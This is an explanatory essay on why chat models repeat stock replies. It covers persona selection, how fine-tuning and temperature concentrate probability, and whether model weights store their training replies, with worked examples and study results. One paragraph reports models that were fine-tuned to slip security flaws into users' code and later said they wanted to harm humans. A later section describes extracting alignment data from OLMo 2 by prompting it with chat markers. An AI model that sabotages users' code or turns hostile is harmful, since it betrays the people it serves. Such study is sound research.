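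The researchers tested the open models SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and Olmo3, with 7 or 32 billion. Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 545 bytes raised the largest model's score to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. In translation from English to French, a program of 499 bytes raised the 7-billion-weight model's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. In general, the best very short programs used prompts, the best medium-length ones used training data, and the best long ones used parameters.

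Vergara-Browne and colleagues use these results to answer the objection about more data. Their definition includes the performance level δ, so it allows the last few points of a score to need far more information than the rest. The largest Olmo3 model fits this description. Half a kilobyte was enough for it to reach 72.2%, and even the largest programs did not improve much on 78.4%. On this reading, Raghavendra and colleagues were right that more examples help, but their finding doesn't refute the hypothesis.

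The reply works, but the researchers decline to say how short a program or how high a score must be to count, which makes the hypothesis a matter of degree and hard to refute. The word "superficial" also fits one of their own results badly, because SmolLM3's accuracy on GSM8K stopped rising only with programs of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model.

They also compared models at different stages of training. With the best programs they found, an Olmo3-7B with random weights solved 1.1% of GSM8K problems, and the pretrained model solved 67.6%. The pretrained model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, a test of following rules such as "use only lowercase". After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made very little difference. By then, the weights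 already contained most of what a long program would have supplied. However, this later training included training data for both tests, which could explain some of the effect.

### What a short program implies about a store

As plain text, 151 kilobytes is about 25,000 words, or some 150 replies of the length URIAL typically produced. Compression might make room for several times as many. That would be enough to hold the pool of sentences behind Amazon's chatbot, but far too little for a ready-made reply to anything a user might ask. The 545-byte program is smaller than ELIZA's two-page script, and most of it is probably code, since the scripts for the prompt-based programs took up 3,704 bits (463 bytes) by themselves. That would leave about 80 bytes for the prompt.

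A base model can therefore reach these scores without a large collection of replies, but a released chat model may still have such replies in its weights. A short program is sufficient for a given score, whereas developers train their models on far more data. SmolLM3's developers used about 150 gigabytes after pretraining, roughly a million times the size of the 151-kilobyte program. The weights could have retained a lot of wording from that data without affecting scores on tests of maths, translation or lowercase letters. These tests also don't measure whether a reply opens with thanks and closes with an offer of help.

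### Selecting a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic give a related account, in which later training selects a character. They credit the general idea to earlier writers. To predict a novel or a forum thread, a model has to predict what each person in it would say, so pretraining produces a model that can simulate many characters. Later training then picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mainly talk to.

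A character has beliefs and dispositions as well as a style, so this account also predicts that training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give it. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which other researchers fine-tuned models to put security flaws into code that users had asked for. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then expressed a desire to harm humans. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code, even though the code was the same. Stored replies could hardly explain the models' hostility, because the training examples contained flawed code but no threats.

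Researchers found a direction in several chat models' internal activity, the "Assistant Axis", that appears to encode being an AI assistant. Pushing the activity the opposite way made the models stop presenting themselves as AI assistants. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant. One would expect this if fine-tuning selects from what the model already has. But Marks and colleagues acknowledge that some internal features are new after training, and that current methods may be better at finding the old ones.

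Some of a chat model's habits do not look like those of any character. Asked "Is 3 + 5 = 8?", Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that this was correct, but then began its answer with "No", called the sum incorrect, and reversed itself in the next sentence. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards "No" on simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. Their best guess is that the model was trying to portray an Assistant who is knowledgeable but also answers "No" to what look like trick questions. A simpler explanation is that training had made "No" so probable as the first word that the model produced it whatever the sum was. People who write about arithmetic rarely contradict themselves like this, so the model is unlikely to have learned the habit from its pretraining text.

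## The view that fine-tuning concentrates probability on common replies

If Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "No" to a correct sum because training had made "No" so probable, explaining the mistake requires neither a character nor a stored reply. The second account of response patterns extends this explanation to most of a chat model's habits. Fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever was common in the example replies, which lowers the probability of the alternatives. The method of picking tokens can then make the less common replies even rarer.

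### Ten replies to "I failed my exam"

Suppose the training data contain ten replies to the message "I failed my exam". Six open with "I'm sorry to hear that", and the other four open with "Oh no", "That's rough", "What happened?" and "You can retake it". A real model builds the opening token by token, but to keep the arithmetic simple, assume the model picks one of the five openings in a single step.

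Training looks for the probabilities that minimise the average loss over the ten replies:

average loss = −0.6 log p(sorry) − 0.1 × [sum of log p over the other four openings]

The minimum is 1.23, and the model reaches it by giving "I'm sorry to hear that" a probability of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1. A model that gave the common opening 0.99 and split the rest equally would have a loss of 2.40, because it would give very little probability to four replies out of ten. The same holds for any other proportions. As Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) note in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, minimising this kind of loss minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A perfectly fitted model therefore copies the proportions in its training data without exaggerating them.

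The temperature setting can exaggerate them afterwards. Dividing the model's scores by τ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 0.6:

0.6^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.427 and 0.1^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.0215

p(sorry) ≈ 0.427 / (0.427 + 4 × 0.0215) ≈ 0.83

| Setting | "I'm sorry to hear that" | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
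| Temperature 1 | 60% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.6 | 83% | 4% |
| Temperature 0.3 | 99% | 0.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

With greedy decoding, the model would begin its reply to this message the same way every time, but at temperature 1 the same weights would produce a different opening four times in ten.

### Where extra narrowing comes from

Training doesn't automatically make a model more and more certain of its most likely reply. Suppose six in ten examples open with "I'm sorry to hear that", and the model has learned to give that opening a probability of 0.6. Each of those six examples then raises the opening's score by an amount proportional to 0.4, and each of the other four lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.6. The increases and decreases cancel exactly, so the score doesn't change overall.

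*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) tested a version of this argument by training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on its own answers to 3,000 factual questions and repeating the process for five rounds. If the answers were exact samples from the model's own distribution, the pushes from training should cancel on average and the model should get no more certain, but in the standard version of the experiment it did. The entropy of its answers, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, fell by 60% over four rounds.

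The standard version had two features that break the cancellation. The model trained on each answer twice, which pulled it towards that particular answer, and the software left out the least probable tokens when sampling, as is common (top-p sampling). Sumit and colleagues changed these separately. The model kept about 80% of its entropy per round in the standard version, 86% with exact sampling, and 94% with a single pass over the answers. Training twice on half the answers took the same number of steps as the single pass but kept 88%, so the number of steps doesn't explain the whole difference. With both changes the entropy stayed flat, as the arithmetic predicts, though they ran this combination only once and the answers were at most 32 tokens long.

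Ordinary fine-tuning tends to go over the same examples several times, and the usual dataset has only one reply for each prompt. The model fits that data best by giving the one reply all the probability. *SED-SFT* (2026) describes the standard loss as driving the model quickly towards that reply, with a significant decline in diversity. Some variety survives because the model can't treat each prompt in isolation. It processes "I failed my exam" and "I didn't pass my driving test" with many of the same weights, so for the first pass or two it learns something closer to an average of the replies to similar messages.

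The fine-tuning data can also be narrow. LIMA's dataset, for example, has deliberately uniform replies. If nine of the ten replies had opened with "I'm sorry to hear that", a perfectly fitted model would use that opening 90% of the time at temperature 1 and about 97% at 0.6. A base model might be able to respond to a failed exam in dozens of ways, but ten replies can show only a few of them, and a perfectly fitted model would give the rest no probability. Klypa and Cherednichenko similarly say that fine-tuned models lose variety because they neglect rarer patterns in the fine-tuning data and forget what they learned in pretraining.

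### The "I don't know" problem

The first clear case of this problem predates today's chat models. Around 2015, researchers began training neural networks on millions of exchanges from Twitter and film subtitles, and the networks kept giving the same few empty answers. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained an LSTM network on 20 million pairs of subtitle lines and listed its most probable replies to simple questions. For "How old are you?" the top reply was "I don't know," followed by "I'm fine," while "Twenty-five" came much lower. "I don't know" was also the top reply to "What are you doing?" and "what is your name?"

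The network had no table of replies, but four strings made up 32% of everything it generated. Two began with "I don't know", and the other two were "Oh my god" and a remark that something didn't seem a good idea. The training data was far less lopsided. "I don't know" occurred in 0.45% of the training sentences, which is a lot for one phrase in such varied data. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, since the 0.45% is for a phrase inside longer sentences and the 32% is for four whole replies. Still, it is hard to believe that the network was merely copying the proportions in its data.

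Part of the explanation is that the software chose replies by beam search, which keeps the most probable partial replies at each step (200 in this case) and looks for the most probable complete one. This puts specific replies at a disadvantage. Suppose a network gives "I don't know" a probability of 30% after "How old are you?" and gives 1% to each of seventy different ages. Plain sampling would produce an age 70% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 would produce "I don't know" 81% of the time, and a search for the most probable reply would always choose it, because it is far more probable than any single age.

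*Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a Stanford dissertation that develops this work, gives the same explanation, that dull replies resemble one another while diverse replies differ in many ways. The results on Twitter data fit this explanation. Greedy decoding, which searches less thoroughly than beam search, gave more varied replies. The ratio of distinct pairs of neighbouring words to all words generated was 0.148 with greedy decoding and 0.107 with beam search.

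*Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen, 2023) defines a reply as generic if it fits equally well in many contexts. "I don't know" can follow almost any question, so training examples on every subject make it more probable, whereas only questions about age and a few other numbers make "Twenty-five" more probable. When a network can't identify what a message is about, its best guess is a reply that is common after all kinds of messages. The networks that Li and colleagues trained behaved roughly this way, giving reasonable answers to "How are you doing?" but falling back on "I don't know what you are talking about" as the messages became more complex.

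In *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017) tested whether the large number of plausible replies causes the problem. Machine translation uses similar networks but doesn't usually have this problem, perhaps because a sentence has far fewer good translations than a message has good replies. When they made a translation task resemble dialogue in this respect, the system produced short and less meaningful sentences. This is better evidence than the dialogue results alone, because the change caused the problem in a system that didn't have it.

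According to Galetzka and colleagues, researchers at the time also blamed common replies on a shortage of data, too little context from earlier in the conversation, and punctuation marks so frequent that they dominated the training signal. Poor training settings contributed too. In *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, Khayrallah (2020) tested whether a network scored "I don't know" higher than the reply it had trained on for the same prompt. Reasonable baseline networks did so most of the time, but better settings reduced this to below 5%. The extreme form of the problem was therefore partly a failure to fit the data, which a better network could avoid.

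### Choosing replies by mutual information

Li and colleagues blamed the standard objective, which considers only how probable the reply is given the message. They proposed choosing the reply by its mutual information with the message, a measure of how much more probable the two are together than they would be if they were unrelated:

log [ p(S, T) / (p(S) p(T)) ] = log p(T | S) − log p(T)

Here S is the message and T the reply. The second term, p(T), is the probability of the reply regardless of the message, so subtracting its logarithm penalises replies that are common everywhere. The version they used has a setting, λ, for the size of the penalty:

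T* = argmax { log p(T | S) − λ log p(T) }, taken over all replies T

In the example about age, suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 30% after this question and 20% after messages in general, while "Twenty-five" has 1% after this question and 0.01% in general. With λ at 0.5, "I don't know" scores −0.40 and "Twenty-five" scores 0, so the age ranks higher.

By Bayes' theorem, the same rule can take another form:

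T* = argmax { (1 − λ) log p(T | S) + λ log p(S | T) }

The new term, p(S | T), is the probability of the message given the reply. One could make a good guess at the question from "Twenty-five", but not from "I don't know".

Both forms needed adjustment. Penalising common replies also penalised fluent ones, and the first form produced ungrammatical sentences until the researchers limited the penalty to the first few words. They chose these words because they largely determine the rest of the sentence. For the second form, they used beam search to generate a long list of candidates and reordered it with another network, trained to predict messages from replies.

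On the subtitle data, the first form more than tripled the share of distinct words in the output, from 0.0056 to 0.0184. On Twitter, the second form raised the share of distinct word pairs from 0.107 to 0.270 and the BLEU score against real replies from 4.31 to 5.22. Human judges preferred it to the baseline by a modest margin. When asked "How much time do you have here?", the original system answered "I don't know." and the new one answered "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." For "How old are you?", the new system's top two candidates were "Twenty-eight." and "Twenty-four.", but the third was "Long."

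The researchers trained the dialogue network in the ordinary way and applied the new rule only when choosing a reply. The more specific replies must therefore have already had some probability under the original weights, even though the old rule didn't select them. This is strong evidence that a network can show a very rigid response pattern without a store of templates, and that changing the selection rule can weaken the pattern without removing anything from the weights.

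This evidence is weaker for current chat models, which start from a far more capable base model and can produce long, specific answers. But parts of those answers are still generic. "I'm sorry to hear that" suits a failed exam, a lost job or a broken leg, though the advice that follows must differ. An offer of further help can end almost any reply. If this view is right, chat models should be most repetitive in their openings and closings. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuning had changed the choice of tokens there, among other places.

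### How training on one reply changes the others

So far the explanation has relied on training examples lending support to one another. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, work out how this happens. They ask what a single training step on prompt x and reply y does to the model's probabilities for some other prompt, x′. For a reply of one token, the answer is approximately:

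change in log p( · | x′) ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

- G is the gap between the model's current probabilities and the training reply. It contains the pushes from the exam example, and it shrinks as the model comes to fit the reply.
- K measures how similar the two inputs are to the network. It is large if changing the weights to suit one input also changes the scores for the other.
- A turns changes in the scores into changes in log-probability, and depends only on the model's current predictions for x′.
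- η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

For example, when a network learns to read handwritten digits, a training step on a picture of a 4 makes the answer "4" more probable for other pictures of a 4. It also makes "4" somewhat more probable for pictures of a 9, which look similar, and has little effect on digits that look different. For a language model, the inputs include the reply so far, and the effects of all the tokens in the training reply add up.

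Ren and Sutherland then fine-tuned several small models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights, on 5,000 examples from two collections of prompts and replies. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability the model assigned to various replies to 500 of the training prompts, including many replies that were not in the training data.

| Reply whose probability they measured | In the training data? | Change during fine-tuning |
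|---|---|---|
| The prompt's own training reply | Yes | Rose throughout |
| The training reply to a different prompt | Yes, but not with this prompt | Rose throughout, more slowly |
| ChatGPT's rewording of the prompt's own reply | No | Rose slightly, then fell |
| A reply to a question in the test set | No | Rose slightly, then fell |
| The prompt's own reply with its words shuffled | No | Fell throughout |

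Two opposing effects explain the table. Training on a reply raises the probability of similar replies, and it lowers the probability of everything else because the probabilities must add up to one. Early on, the first effect is strong enough to raise the probability of even replies that the model never trained on. As the model fits its training replies, the gap G shrinks and the first effect weakens, so the untrained replies begin to lose probability. Shuffled words resemble normal English so little that they get almost no benefit from the first effect.

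The second row matters most for response patterns. A reply to one question became more probable as an answer to a different question, although the model had never trained on the two together. If "I'm sorry to hear that" is common after exams, illnesses and lost jobs, training on each of those examples also makes it more probable after a cancelled flight, even if the data contain no sympathetic reply about flights. Replies to different prompts therefore become more alike. The opening may not become more probable where it was already common, because examples with other openings make those openings more probable there too. The researchers suggest that the same effect may explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with material from another.

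They also found signs that form matters more than meaning. They had ChatGPT write two variants of each reply, one with the same meaning in different words and one with the same format but a different meaning. The models usually gave the second kind a higher probability. This is only suggestive, since those sentences may have been easier to predict for other reasons. More strikingly, training on one ChatGPT reply raised the probability of other ChatGPT replies, however different their meaning. A dataset full of one chatbot's writing could therefore make that chatbot's turns of phrase more likely on every subject.

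Preference training can concentrate probability in another way, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. Methods such as DPO push down a rejected reply, and the probability it loses goes to other replies. If training pushes down only "Oh no" in the fitted model from the exam example, the earlier rule applies in reverse. The score of "Oh no" falls, and every other opening's score rises in proportion to its own probability. The score of "I'm sorry to hear that", at 0.6, rises six times as much as that of "That's rough", at 0.1. One large step, of size 1, raises the common opening from 60% to 75% and cuts "That's rough" from 10% to 7.5%, although nobody rejected it. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO experiments, almost every reply they tracked became less probable, while the tokens that the model already favoured gained probability rapidly.

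### Whether this is a store by another name

A sceptic could object that this view only renames the store. If "I'm sorry to hear that" gets 83% of the probability after bad news, then saying that it lies in a "high-probability region" may just be another way of saying that the model has stored it. Variety and a preference for common replies don't answer the objection, because a system with stored templates can show both, as Amazon's chatbot did.

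If fine-tuning promoted one entry in a store of templates, sentences outside the store would be unaffected. If it instead shapes a probability distribution, training on a reply should also affect new wordings of it, by an amount that depends on how similar they are. The probability of ChatGPT's rewordings rose early, while that of shuffled words fell steadily, and both results fit a distribution much better than a store.

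A program that looked up each prompt in its training data would return the reply paired with it, but the networks that Khayrallah tested often scored "I don't know" above the reply they had trained on. One could suppose that the store contains only generic replies, but one would then have to explain how the same network ranks "Twenty-eight" first under a different rule.

How often a model uses a pattern should also depend on the pattern's share of the data. Suppose a developer rewrote three of the six sympathetic replies in the exam example so that each had its own new opening. A model fitted to the new data would use "I'm sorry to hear that" 30% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.6, its use would fall from 83% to 47%. A store of templates would still contain the sentence, and how often it came up would depend on the rule for ranking entries. A store that ranked entries by their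 frequency in the data could imitate this result, but only for the openings on its list.

The hardest case for the concentration account is a long, unusual reply that occurs only once in the training data. Its wording isn't common, so frequency does little to explain why a model would reproduce it. Ren and Sutherland's results on this are mixed. Replies from the training set kept gaining probability even after the wrong question, while similar replies from the test set began to lose it, so training on a particular reply did store some information about that reply in the weights. But the memorization was weak in these small models. The average log-probability of a training reply after its own prompt rose from about −130 to −90, and −90 corresponds to a probability of roughly 10⁻³⁹, far too low for plain sampling to produce the whole reply word for word. If other models can reproduce long replies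 that occurred only a few times in their training data, the frequency of common phrases can't be the whole explanation.

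## The view that the weights hold the training replies

One could argue that a chat model's weights store the training replies in compressed form, much as a JPEG file stores a photograph. A JPEG file contains no list of pixels, and changing one byte can spoil a large part of the picture, yet everyone agrees that the file stores the photograph. On this view, the weights fail the tests of listing and editing, two of the five marks of a store, only because training has compressed the replies. Compressed storage would also explain how a model could reproduce a long reply that it had seen only a few times.

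Two well-known descriptions of language models suggest this view. In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots", which stitch together pieces of language from their training data according to how the pieces tend to combine, without reference to meaning. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls what they do "approximate retrieval". He points out that a database returns a record exactly as someone entered it, whereas a language model rebuilds a likely completion word by word, and the result may not match anything in its training data.

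Both descriptions mainly serve to argue that the models don't understand or reason, and neither requires the weights to hold whole replies. A model that recombines pieces a few words long can give a familiar-sounding answer that nobody has written before. Arguing for a compressed store requires evidence about what the weights contain and what the model outputs.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

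Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, looked inside the network. Current chat models are transformers, and about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights are in its feed-forward layers. Each of these layers takes in a list of numbers, x, that represents the text so far, and computes:

FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Each key kᵢ is a row of one weight matrix, and each value vᵢ is a row of another. The product x · kᵢ measures how well the text matches the key, and f turns negative results into zero. The layer then adds up the values, each multiplied by the strength of its match. The formula is almost the same as that of a key-value memory, which finds entries by comparing the input with a set of keys.

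The model in the experiment had 16 layers, each with 4,096 pairs of keys and values, and was trained on Wikipedia articles. Geva and colleagues picked 160 keys at random and, for each one, found the 25 training passages that matched it most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every key. One key responded to text ending in the word "press", and another to text about television shows.

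The values favoured particular next tokens. In the upper layers, a value's top token was the actual next token of its key's best-matching passage up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

The weights therefore contain entries that can be listed, 65,536 of them in this model, and the network matches its input against them. This is the closest thing to a store that anyone has found in a standard transformer. But each entry links a pattern in the text to higher scores for certain next tokens, and none of the entries is a reply. The network also combines many entries at once. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's entries, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single entry.

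In the exceptions, where at least one memory predicted the same token as its layer, the token was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time, and the text so far was under five tokens long in 43% of cases. Geva and colleagues suggest that single memories may have "cached" very common patterns. A chat model's stock openings might be produced partly this way, though a whole sentence would need a series of such memories, and the small model they studied had no training on dialogue. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes one interpretation of a feed-forward layer as a module for retrieving knowledge.

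### Training examples added into the weights

A more general argument starts from how gradient descent changes the weights. Take a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Each training step adds to W the product of the input the layer received at that step, xₜ, and a correction, eₜ. After training, the layer's output is:

W x = W₀ x + Σₜ eₜ (xₜ · x)

W₀ is the matrix before training. The sum is another key-value memory, with past inputs as keys and corrections as values. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) points out that this holds for any linear layer trained by gradient descent, so one can write the layer directly as a function of its training data.

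Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, extended the idea to whole networks. A kernel machine keeps its training examples and compares each new input with them, so that, as *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) explains, the closest examples are responsible for the output. Domingos proved that if the steps of gradient descent are infinitely small, a trained network's output y for an input x is:

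y = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

The sum runs over the training examples xᵢ. The coefficient aᵢ reflects how strongly training was still correcting the output for that example, and b is the network's output before training. K measures how similarly the network treats two inputs. It is much like the K in Ren and Sutherland's account of learning, but Domingos sums it over all of training.

Suppose a base model gives "I'm sorry to hear that" a score of −1 as a reply to "My flight was cancelled". The fine-tuning data contain replies about a failed exam and a lost job that begin with this phrase, and a reply about the color of the sky that doesn't. If the similarities of these examples to the flight message are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and their coefficients are 1, 1 and −1, the new score is −1 + 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0. All the examples contribute to the new score, although none is about a flight.

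Domingos concludes that a network's weights are "effectively a superposition of the training examples", which he thinks helps explain why networks sometimes replay whole examples. If he is right, the sympathetic opening comes from a weighted match against every example in the fine-tuning set.

The theorem has limits, several of which Domingos states himself:

- Real training takes steps of a finite size. Domingos argues that they are usually small enough for the approximation to hold, but leaves open what happens when they are not.
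- In an ordinary kernel machine, the coefficients are fixed after training. Here aᵢ and b change with each new input, so nobody could write out one table of coefficients and use it for every prompt.
- The proof covers gradient descent on all the data or on random batches. Domingos expects a similar result for other variants but did not prove one, and developers usually train language models with a variant called Adam.
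- The starting network remains in the formula as b. For a fine-tuned model, b is the base model's own output, which may do most of the work.

A simpler objection is that the theorem also applies to models that clearly don't store their training data. Fitting a straight line to a thousand points by gradient descent produces a kernel machine, and the line's slope is a weighted sum of the data. Yet the line has only two parameters, and countless other sets of points would give the same line, so the original points can't be recovered from it. A language model has billions of weights and could retain more, but the same reasoning applies. The theorem shows how the training examples contributed to the weights, and only an experiment can show whether the examples can be recovered from them.

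### Recovering fine-tuning examples from OLMo 2

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) showed that training a model to behave as an assistant doesn't stop it from emitting text from its training data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Barbero, Gu and colleagues asked how much of the later training data, including the example conversations, they could recover. They chose OLMo 2 13B because its developers had published that data. The model has 13 billion weights and went through supervised fine-tuning on 939,344 pairs of questions and answers.

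Barbero and colleagues' method relies on the chat markup. A base model doesn't normally see these markers until its later training, so they expected the markers to prompt the model to produce material from that stage. They gave OLMo 2 only the marker for the start of a text and the one that opens the user's turn, and let it continue at temperature 1. The model wrote a question itself and then usually answered it.

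They first generated 100,000 texts in this way and looked for the closest training example to each. Their main measure, Levenshtein similarity, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions of characters needed to turn one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer text

Almost none of the texts counted as memorised under string matching with a threshold of 0.9, which Google's Gemini team had used for approximate memorisation. Barbero and colleagues then generated a million texts and measured embedding similarity instead, with a threshold of 0.95. Far more texts had a match, and the researchers estimate that string matching misses at least nine-tenths of what someone can extract.

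One of their examples supports the change. OLMo 2 produced a multiple-choice question asking for the value of (12)^3 x 6^4 ÷ 432. The training data contain the same question with the same correct option, 5184, but four different wrong options. The two versions had an embedding similarity of 0.986 but a string similarity of only 0.699. As in the training example, the model's explanation began with "Given Exp." and had 12³ written as "(12)3", with the exponent on the line. A model writing a new exercise would be unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place.

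Barbero and colleagues also searched in the other direction, for the generated text closest to each training example. Some examples were recovered much better than others. Recovery was better when the earlier training data contained similar examples, and apparently when the fine-tuning set contained many versions of the same problem. These results count somewhat against the idea of a store that holds every reply. They also mean that frequency still explains a good deal of what the model reproduces, as the concentration view predicts.

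The researchers also found copying after reinforcement learning. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained to solve problems by trial and reward, reproduced a training question about dividing polynomials word for word. The probability of some training questions rose from 10⁻¹¹ in the base model to 10⁻⁵. The researchers found this surprising because the reward depends on the answer and doesn't directly make the question more probable.

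### Copies and new members of a family

Barbero and colleagues use "memorised" broadly, to include reproducing the "patterns, templates, and semantic structure" of training data, which would cover many response patterns. In a footnote, they say that they "make no statement" about whether a model "contains" its training data as bits or code, or whether someone could retrieve any given example perfectly. They therefore don't claim to have shown that a store exists, although a reader who saw only the tenfold figure might think they do.

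Their own examples show how much the 0.95 threshold lets in. All of these texts passed it:

| Generated text | What it shares with the closest training example | Embedding similarity | Best string similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The size of a bank loan at 12% interest | Nearly the whole question and the answer | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Which of two sentences is nonsensical | The same two sentences about putting out a fire | 0.97 | 0.59 |
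| Rounding numbers to powers of 2 | Most of the instructions, with different numbers | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| How tall Emily is now | The story, with one height and one relative changed | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Five equations to solve | The format, with different equations | 0.95 | 0.60 |

String matching misses the bank loan, a clear case of copying, because the training example also contains answer options and a worked solution. The last two rows are different. In the training data, Emily grew 6 inches, from 55 to 61. OLMo 2 changed her starting height to 54 inches and carried the change through the working to the correct answer, 60, whereas returning the stored reply would have given 61. In the last row, the model correctly solved five equations, none of which appears in the matched example.

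These texts look like new exercises of a common type. Fine-tuning sets contain many exercises that differ only in their names and numbers. If a model has learned the pattern and writes a new exercise, it will closely resemble an existing one, and the more exercises of that type there are, the closer the nearest match will tend to be. A high embedding score can't distinguish this from copying.

To test for memorisation, someone could remove a random tenth of each family before fine-tuning and later compare the generated texts with both the removed examples and an equally large sample of the training examples. The samples must be the same size because a larger one offers more chances of a close match. If the generated texts are just as close to the removed examples as to the training examples, the similarity is due to generalisation. If they are closer to the training examples, the difference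 is evidence of memorisation.

Barbero and colleagues did not compare the generated texts with held-out examples. They say the texts are far closer to the training data than one might expect from the same distribution, but without that comparison it is hard to know what to expect. Their only baseline was a shorter prompt. For 1,000 texts generated from the start marker alone, the average best score was 0.857, and adding the marker for the user's turn raised it to 0.892. This shows that chat markup steers the model towards material like its fine-tuning data, which would happen whether the model was copying or composing. Loose matches also score high, which leaves only a narrow range for closer ones. For example, a question about who the main character is in a film scored 0.80 against a request to write a story about self-discovery.

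Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, did use held-out text, though in pretraining. They trained small models on carefully deduplicated web text, then tested whether the models could complete a passage exactly from its first 32 tokens. With very small training sets, the models could complete every passage. As the training set grew, the success rate fell until it almost exactly matched the rate for 10,000 passages the models had never seen. By then, all the apparent extraction was due to generalisation. A model can therefore reproduce a training passage without having memorised it, though the study doesn't show that this happens in OLMo 2, whose fine-tuning set is small for the model's size and full of near-duplicates.

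Some of the copying in OLMo 2 is hard to explain away. The model reproduced word for word an ungrammatical question that begins "The sale price sarees listed for Rs.400" and asks for the price after successive discounts of 10% and 5%. It also put the correct answer, 342, in the same place among the options, but then multiplied wrongly, got 324, and chose a different option altogether. The weights evidently held enough to rebuild the question, but the model didn't reproduce the correct answer that came with it.

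This matters for the claim that the weights hold training *replies*. In several of the best matches, the copied text is largely the user's question, which fine-tuning often leaves out of the loss. Barbero and colleagues suggest that training on an answer can also raise the probability of its question, if the changes in the weights that favour one happen to favour the other:

change in log p(question) ≈ η × ∇ log p(answer | question) · ∇ log p(question)

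The two gradients show which changes to the weights would make the answer and the question more probable, and η is the learning rate. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive, and making the answer more probable also makes the question more probable. The researchers call this speculation. The model could also have learned some of the questions during pretraining, since the best-recovered examples tended to resemble text in the pretraining data. Either way, a well-recovered question is weaker evidence about response patterns than a well-recovered reply would be.

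### A model trained on the recovered data

Barbero and colleagues also tested whether the generated texts could stand in for the original dataset. They collected about 930,000, used Gemini 2.5 to filter and process them, and fine-tuned the smaller OLMo 2 7B base model on the result. They fine-tuned another copy on the original data for comparison. The scores, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | Original data | Generated data |
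|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| PopQA (facts) | 25.3 | 24.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 66.2 | 50.3 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 59.5 | 59.2 |

The generated data did about as well as the original overall, except on IFEval. The researchers suspect that the model generated too few examples of the kind IFEval tests. A competitor with access to the weights could get much of the benefit of the training data without seeing it, which is a risk for a company whose advantage lies in that data.

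This result is weaker evidence that the weights hold the dataset. New exercises of the same kinds would also make good training data, and a model trained on an incomplete copy of the original data would not be expected to beat one trained on the original on BBH, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Gemini's filtering may have helped. Benchmark scores are in any case an imprecise test here, because a 151-kilobyte program brought another base model close to its best result on GSM8K.

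### How much the weights can hold

A compressed store of the training replies would have to fit in the model's weights. Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise by training small GPT-style models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, which gives 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. Random strings have no patterns to generalise from, so a model that predicts them better than chance must have memorised something about them.

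For each model, the researchers increased the number of strings until the total amount memorised stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings. Across models of different sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

Memorisation is harder to measure in ordinary text because a model can predict much of it without having seen it. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the model under test with a reference model trained on much broader data. If the reference model would need 100 bits to encode a reply and the model under test needs only 60, the model under test has memorised 40 bits about that reply. The rest of its ability to predict the reply is general knowledge of the language. This is a better definition than a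 similarity threshold because it does not count text as memorised when any good model could easily predict it.

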